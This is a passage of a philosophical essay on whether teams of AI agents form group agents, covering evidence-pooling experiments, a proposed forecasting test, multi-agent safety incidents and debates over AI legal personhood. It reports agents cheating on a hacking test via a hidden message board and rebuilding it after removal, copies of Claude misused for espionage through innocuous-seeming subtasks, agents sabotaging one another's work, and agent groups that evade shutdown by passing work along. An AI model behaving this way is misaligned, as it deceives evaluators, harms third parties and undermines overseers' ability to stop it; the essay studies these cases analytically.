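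Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the evidence was split among the agents. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse candidate. Each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts should have led the group to choose the better one. The agents discussed the choice and voted.

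Groups running the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If we had treated one of the weaker groups as a single rational agent that knew whatever its members knew, we would usually have predicted the wrong choice. We would have predicted better by considering the members one at a time and expecting them to rely on the facts they had in common.

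An interpretivist could say that a group believes only what its members have told one another. That is reasonable, since a person can also fail to connect things they know. But it means we can't work out what the group believes just by adding up the information inside it. The gap between the models also suggests that treating a group as one reasoner may become more accurate as its members get better at sharing what they know.

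### Losing a worker and losing a director

A team like the one in August should easily keep working after losing a worker, since another agent can look up the unfinished statement and take it on. This is only weak evidence of a group agent, because the new worker would probably be a copy of the same model, and copies often do the same thing even when they aren't on a team.

Anthropic replaced much more than one worker between August and November. It used a different model, put a lead agent in place of the human director and swapped Prove2Me for an ordinary database, and the new team still proved the theorem. There were two teams, and they had the same goal because Anthropic gave it to both, so this isn't a case of one system keeping its goal while every part of it was replaced. If a client hires one builder in spring and another in autumn to put up the same kind of house, the lasting aim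 is the client's, and the builders don't form an agent that has wanted the house since spring.

How a team fares without its director depends on what the director was doing. Peng chose the theorem and occasionally changed the order of work. If he had left after the third day, the agents would probably have continued, perhaps less efficiently. The November team finished without human steering. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes another team of 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program without active human intervention. So these teams aren't like Pettit's marionette, which collapses when nobody is pulling the strings.

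They depend more on their directors in another way. If Peng had announced on the fifth day that he wanted a different theorem, the agents would presumably have dropped Fermat's and started on the new one. A company also changes direction when its owners tell it to, but it normally keeps other aims, such as paying its debts, which help us predict how it will carry out the order and when it will object. We have no comparable reason to think the Fermat team wanted anything beyond what its instructions specified.

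A lead agent may be easier to do without than a human director. In one of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Some groups had a "CEO" that assigned the work, while others had only an instruction to form teams. Having a CEO made little difference. However, all the games were bad, so the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen if a successful team lost its lead halfway through.

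### A proposal for a three-way test

These cases don't settle the matter, because nobody disturbed the teams to find out which explanation would predict their response. In the test proposed below, researchers would set up many teams like the November one, let each work for a few hours, and then disturb it. Before each disturbance, three forecasters would write down how likely they thought various outcomes were.

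The first forecaster would see only the task statement. The second would study the members, using their private notes and the results of testing copies of them in isolation. The third would treat the team as a single agent, infer its goals and beliefs from its shared plan and record of decisions, and work out what a rational agent with those goals and beliefs would do. The second and third forecasters would get the same amount of reading material and computing time. The table gives examples of what each forecaster might predict.

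| Disturbance | From the task statement | From the members | From the group as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace half the workers with a different model | Work continues, by some route | The new workers use the methods they prefer when alone | The new workers continue with the team's chosen method |
| Remove the lead | Work continues | The helpers wait for instructions | Another agent takes over and keeps to the lead's plan |
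| Forbid a lemma on which the main route depends | The team finds another route or fails | Workers try several routes separately | The team settles on one new route and reassigns the work |
| Show a few workers a counterexample to a statement that the team has accepted | No particular change | Those workers avoid the statement and the rest go on using it | The team withdraws the statement and checks everything that relied on it |

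The members' column depends on the results of the single-agent tests. If helpers tested alone usually step in when a lead disappears, the second forecaster should predict that too. The group forecaster must also specify the group's goal in advance, because otherwise any outcome could be made to fit, as with the lectern.

Researchers could score the forecasts in bits, with a penalty of −log₂ p for a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that the researchers remove the lead from 40 teams and another agent takes over in 30 of them.

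| Forecaster | Probability given to a takeover | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | 50% | 40.0 bits |
| Members | 20% | 72.9 bits |
| Group as an agent | 75% | 32.5 bits |

The group forecast beats the task statement by about 7.5 bits here. If we started with even odds between the two, we should now favour the group forecast by about 190 to one.

If the task statement did as well as the other two, we would have no reason to look beyond the director's request and the agents' willingness to carry it out. The team would be something the director uses, however complicated it is inside.

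If the members' forecast did best, or did as well as the group's for the same effort, the team would be like the stadium crowd. Its behaviour might be impressive, but we could explain it by what each agent wanted and knew. Anthropic's experiment with divided evidence is a small example of this result for the weaker models.

If the group forecast clearly won, an interpretivist would have grounds to say that there is another agent besides the members. A critic might reply that it won only because its forecaster had the shared plan. The researchers could test this by giving the plan to the members' forecaster too and repeating the comparison. If the group's advantage disappeared, the plan would have been useful information about what the members were going to do. If the advantage remained because working out the plan's effects on 1,000 separate agents took too long, treating the group as an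 agent would make prediction easier, as attributing beliefs to a person does.

Removing the lead would probably be the most informative disturbance, because it tests the target challenge, the claim that we are really interpreting whoever is in charge. If forecasts from the lead's own notes were as good as the group's before the removal but much worse afterwards, while the group's remained accurate, then the goal would not have belonged only to the lead.

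The researchers would also need a control. They could give the same 60 statements to agents with no database or common files, and ask the group forecaster to treat them as a team. If those forecasts were just as accurate, their success would come from the agents' similarity. This is a real danger because agents built on one model can make the same choices independently. When 30 such agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their copy of the project.

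### Have groups of AI agents acquired goals of their own?

In a directed team, at least the goal has a known source. Researchers who study multi-agent risks worry about goals that nobody assigned. A 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, quotes this warning in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* and thinks that threats of this kind have materialised in recent incidents.

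The warning covers both capabilities and goals, but the evidence is much better for capabilities. In the most serious incident Anderson discusses, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on another company. They shared methods of attack, and some might have failed without this help. But their goal was to get the answers to the test. Agents seem to have looked for others mainly when they were stuck, and they were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

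The group was fairly robust. OpenAI once cleared the message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. An interpretivist could say that the group wanted to keep its means of communication. The critic would say that each agent that got stuck had the same reason to look for help as before. To decide between these accounts, we would need to know whether the agents who rebuilt the board were continuing something they had learned about from others or starting afresh.

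Anderson offers two explanations for why the agents behaved so badly together. Contact with the group may have made each agent worse, or the group may itself have been an agent, with worse aims than its members had. Anderson also cites a study in which organisations of AI agents often acted less ethically than the same model did alone. That finding fits both explanations. People in a crowd may break windows that they wouldn't break alone, and we can predict this from how each person responds to being in a crowd.

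In another incident, a hacking group used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless, and gave these tasks to other copies of Claude. None of those copies needed to have espionage as its goal, although the team was plainly engaged in it. Someone who interpreted only the individual copies would have missed the purpose of the campaign. But the hackers had that purpose in mind, so we don't need to posit a group agent to account for it.

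A group can also be hard to stop without wanting to continue. Anderson mentions a proof that agents who each accept correction may form a group that does not. Something similar could happen if three agents have instructions to stop whenever someone tells them to, and to hand any unfinished work to a colleague. If we stop them one at a time and later restart them for other jobs, the work can keep circulating. None of the agents is resisting us, and we can predict this from the rule about unfinished work. We would make worse predictions if we attributed a desire to survive to the group, since it would do nothing to prevent us from stopping all three at once.

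Jørgensen and colleagues, who ran the simulation of voters, share Hammond's concern that simple AI systems might accidentally combine into a "super-agent" with goals of its own. In an appendix on language-model agents, they suggest using their causal framework to find out whether a group has such a goal and what it is. They mention agents that communicate directly, share a memory or affect one another through a common environment. The appendix reports no case in which anyone has found such a goal.

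The framework doesn't apply straightforwardly to a team like the Fermat one. It describes agents whose strategies have settled into an equilibrium, whereas the August team changed its plans from hour to hour. The framework's theorem that members with fixed policies can't form a non-trivial agent raises a further problem, because a language model's weights needn't change while it works. If everything an agent reads counts as information to which it responds, its policy is fixed, and the theorem may rule out a collective agent however well the team adapts. If its instructions count as part of its policy, new instructions change the policy, and the theorem no longer applies.

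A truce is perhaps the nearest thing to an unassigned common aim in Anthropic's experiments. Researchers had three copies of a model work on one program and told each to translate it into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon began locking one another out and destroying one another's work. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent winning by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in an agreement to stop fighting.

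Nobody had told these agents to seek peace, and we would have expected a longer fight from their three task statements. But we can understand the truce in the same way as a truce between three people who discover that their employers have given them conflicting orders. Each agent realises that it can't finish its job without doing damage, and that the others are in the same position. To show that the three had acquired a goal as a group, we would have to find that the truce lasted when most of them, considered separately, would have gone back to fighting.

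## Electronic persons: is a small degree of agency harmless?

As a fourth reply to the overattribution objection, an interpretivist could say that the three agents that made a truce had a little agency as a group, without asking whether they had become a group agent. The interpretivist can say the same about a traffic jam, because nothing troubling follows from so small a degree of agency. Nobody has to respect the jam's preferences or penalize it for delays.

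### Degrees of agency

The best support for this reply is Dennett's enriched thermostat, because no single added connection turns it into a believer. Anyone who draws a line between believers and non-believers has to explain why a machine with one connection fewer than the simplest believer has no beliefs at all.

But the lack of a sharp line doesn't mean that everything has a little agency. People can be more or less rich, and nobody can say exactly where being rich begins, but someone with no money isn't slightly rich. If we measure agency by predictive gain, the jam has none. The reply is more useful for something like a honeybee swarm, where attributing a goal improves our predictions a little.

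Some human groups also belong in the middle of the scale. In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, Roelofs calls a group "quasi-agential" if its members agree about many things and readily act together on what they agree about. To do this, they must know what the others think and want, be able to coordinate, and be willing to do their share. Five friends who all want to go to a bar may each stay at home because none knows that the others want to go. A village of a hundred people who talk often and care about one another can avoid such failures. We can then predict that the villagers will act together on what nearly all of them want, without working out what each thinks about each of the others.

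Roelofs still doesn't consider the village a group agent. It has no view on topics that divide the villagers, and it doesn't reliably correct inconsistencies between the opinions they share. Reducing one of these faults makes the other worse. Treating every majority opinion as the village's view gives it views on more topics, but they may conflict, as the hiring committee's did. Requiring near unanimity reduces the conflicts but leaves fewer views from which to predict anything.

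Roelofs's account gives the village a much higher degree of agency than the traffic jam. Drivers in a jam all want to get moving, and they probably know this about one another, but they can't coordinate, so the shared desire doesn't lead them to act together.

### Several dimensions

Other philosophers doubt that a single scale is enough. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) describes two accounts that use several dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2026) give each AI system a profile of its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and the generality of its abilities. Dung (2025) uses goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

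A profile of separate scores is more informative than a total. Efficacy is roughly how much a system can change its surroundings, and a traffic jam that delays ten thousand drivers changes far more than a mouse does. If we added up the scores, a large enough jam might count as more of an agent than the mouse, even though its effects serve no goal.

Fourie's typology classifies agency by kind, not by degree. It separates moral from legal agency, individual from collective, and human from non-human. It also separates legal agency from legal personhood, which is the capacity to have rights and duties. A newborn can own a house but can't sell it, so a newborn is a legal person with hardly any legal agency. Legal status therefore needn't increase with agency, which helps the claim that a small degree of agency is harmless.

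However, the typology is less helpful with swarms. A company is the standard example of a collective, non-human legal agent. A swarm of AI agents that people could sue would fall into the same category, even if it had no directors, address or bank account.

### Who can be held responsible?

Pettit distinguishes personal agents from other agents. A dog and the robot that tidies the kitchen both pursue goals, but neither can make a promise. A personal agent can speak for itself, commit itself to doing something and answer for failing to do it. A company can do this because its members authorise some people to speak for it and then act in line with what those people say. If a company promises to deliver goods by Friday and doesn't, the customer can demand an explanation from it.

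In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit set three requirements for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them based on that judgement. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes related conditions for a single AI system. It must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does, as they don't when a sleepwalker breaks a vase.

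If responsibility requires all this, an interpretivist can attribute a simple goal to a honeybee swarm without holding the swarm responsible for what it does. If the swarm stings a walker, the walker might sue the beekeeper, and the case would depend on what the beekeeper did, not on whether the swarm had a goal. The dispute over who caused the flash crash was similar.

Pettit also gives a reason to hold companies responsible, not only individuals. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge and 193 people died. An official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but the courts convicted no individual. Pettit argues that unless we hold companies responsible in such cases, people may be able to arrange things so that nobody is held responsible.

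He would even extend this to some groups that aren't yet agents. As Roelofs explains, Pettit calls these groups "embryonic" and thinks it can be useful to treat them as agents in the hope that they will organise themselves and become agents. Blame might have this effect on a neglectful residents' association, whose members can meet and appoint a treasurer, but it can't if a group's members never learn of the blame or have already dispersed.

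### The European Parliament's suggestion

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a law on robots. Its drafters worried that if a robot learned for itself and then hurt someone, the victim might not be able to show that any particular person was at fault. They wanted the Commission to consider options including the creation, "in the long run", of a new legal status for at least the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

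The Parliament reasoned partly that the more autonomous robots are, the less we can regard them as simple tools of their makers and owners. Someone who thinks a little agency is harmless has to resist this step from more autonomy to a new legal status. But the Parliament also accepted that for now a human must bear the responsibility, and suggested that a robot's trainer should bear more of it the more the robot could learn and the longer its training lasted. Under that rule, attributing more agency to a machine increases a person's responsibility.

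In April 2018 more than 150 experts wrote to the Commission to oppose the new status. They thought science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots, and called the proposal "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews 2018). By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories (RENFORCE Blog 2018).

The experts rejected two models for the status. Robots might acquire human rights if they were persons in the same way as human beings. If they were persons in the same way as companies, the law would wrongly imply that human beings represented and directed them (TechSPARK, *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity*, 2018). This argument isn't conclusive, because a legislature could create a status that carried a duty to pay compensation and little else.

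The critics had a stronger point when they feared, as Gizmodo reported, that the status would let manufacturers escape liability. The Parliament had also suggested limiting the liability of makers and owners who paid into a compensation fund. It didn't want people to receive less for an injury merely because a robot had caused it, but it allowed limits on compensation for property damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot burns down a warehouse worth €2 million and the limit is €500,000. The warehouse owner loses €1.5 million, even if the maker could have prevented the fire. The limit was a separate suggestion, so this could happen without electronic persons. But the new status would make the limit easier to defend, because the maker could say that the robot was responsible.

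The Commission never proposed the status. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said, in a resolution on liability for AI, that it was unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality. Under product liability rules that the EU adopted in 2024, software counts as a product, and people can claim against its maker if a defect harms them.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have gone further and ruled the status out. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's law of April 2026 excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code (FastDemocracy). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a similar law that would also prevent people from using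 AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

An interpretivist can consistently accept a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, since interpretivism is about beliefs and goals, not legal rights. Some of the newer bills also declare that AI systems are not conscious, but that doesn't settle whether attributing beliefs and goals to them helps predict their behavior.

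The bans may do less for accountability than their supporters hope. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, and that a ban doesn't clarify which company should pay. If a victim can't prove negligence, the ban on suing the machine doesn't help. For this reason, Kaste (2026) reported in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, some legal scholars think it may soon be necessary to pursue AI systems as well as the companies behind them. A more direct solution would be to make the company pay without proof of negligence.

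### From one robot to a swarm

The Parliament was thinking of individual robots. It wanted each one to have a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its compensation fund and who had paid into it. This makes sense for something that remains a single object.

Suppose 300 people each send a shopping agent to buy a concert ticket. The agents start sharing tips, buy every ticket and resell most of them at a profit. None of the owners asked for this. The developer of the agents says the swarm did it, and if a court accepts that, the developer has less reason to explain why the agents had no limit on ticket purchases. The fans who missed out can't collect anything from the swarm, because the profits went to the owners' accounts.

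It is also unclear which agents make up the swarm. By the time the case reaches court, the owners may have deleted half of the agents and replaced others with newer models. Giving every agent a number would help to identify the owners, but not the group. To give the group a number, someone would first need a rule for which agents belonged to it. Companies have such rules, as well as money of their own and people who can speak for them in court.

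AI Frontiers notes that the four state laws don't address whether AI agents may run a corporation. If they may, a swarm of agents could own property and make contracts through a company, without any court deciding that the agents or the swarm were persons.

AI Frontiers also gives an argument for legal status that doesn't depend on consciousness. An AI system with goals of its own would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might make it obey the law. This works on a group only if the threat changes what the group does. The shopping agents were working for their owners, so a fine on the owners or the developer would probably achieve more.

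Small degrees of agency could also add up. Twenty agents can form 1,048,555 different groups of two or more. If each group had a tiny amount of agency, and this gave it a tiny claim, perhaps to computing time or a say in some decision, the groups' claims together might outweigh those of the people affected. An interpretivist can avoid most of this by counting a group as an agent only if its supposed goals improve our predictions, but that means going back to the stricter replies.

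### New conditions

AI safety researchers have raised another objection, about what a degree of agency lets us expect. They want to know how a system will behave in circumstances new to it, including ones in which it could do great harm. Even if a goal has fitted the system's behaviour so far, that doesn't explain why it should continue to fit.

For example, a team of agents may have kept a hospital stocked for a year. Its record fits both the goal of giving patients what they need and the goal of keeping stock figures above a target. In a severe shortage, a team with the first goal would look for substitutes that doctors could use, while a team with the second might fill the shelves with whatever was cheap. We can't tell from a year of normal deliveries which response to expect, however accurately both goals predicted those deliveries.

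Interpretivists can answer that an interpretation must also predict well in new conditions. This is a reasonable requirement, but we can't know in advance from an interpretation's past success alone that it meets it. As Bennett said, we need some further reason to expect the pattern to continue. That reason could come from how developers trained the agents or how the team responded to a simulated shortage.

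A low score can also mislead us. How well Anthropic's groups pooled evidence divided among their members depended heavily on the model they ran. An operator could change the model overnight, and a group that had hardly behaved like a single reasoner might begin to do so. Anyone who reports a measured degree of agency should therefore state the conditions of the measurement, including the model, the number of agents and the tools they had.

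### Thresholds for different purposes

The law often has to draw lines on a continuous scale. Children mature gradually, but in England they can be criminally responsible at ten and can't marry until eighteen. The ages differ because they govern different decisions. A scale of agency would need similar thresholds before anyone could use it to decide how to treat a group. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about rights, since a status that only imposes liability is very different from one that includes a vote.

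To use a group's supposed goal in forecasts, we need evidence that it predicts better than the members' goals do in the conditions that interest us. Fining the group makes sense only if it has something to lose, will still exist when the fine is due, and is likely to change its behaviour as a result. Blaming it requires more, including that it can judge what it is doing and keep commitments. A quasi-agential village might meet only the first threshold, while a large company might meet all three.

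Safety precautions shouldn't depend on any such threshold. Loosely connected programs can do a lot of damage without having a goal as a group, as the flash crash showed, so their designers and owners should have to guard against foreseeable harm however little agency the group has.
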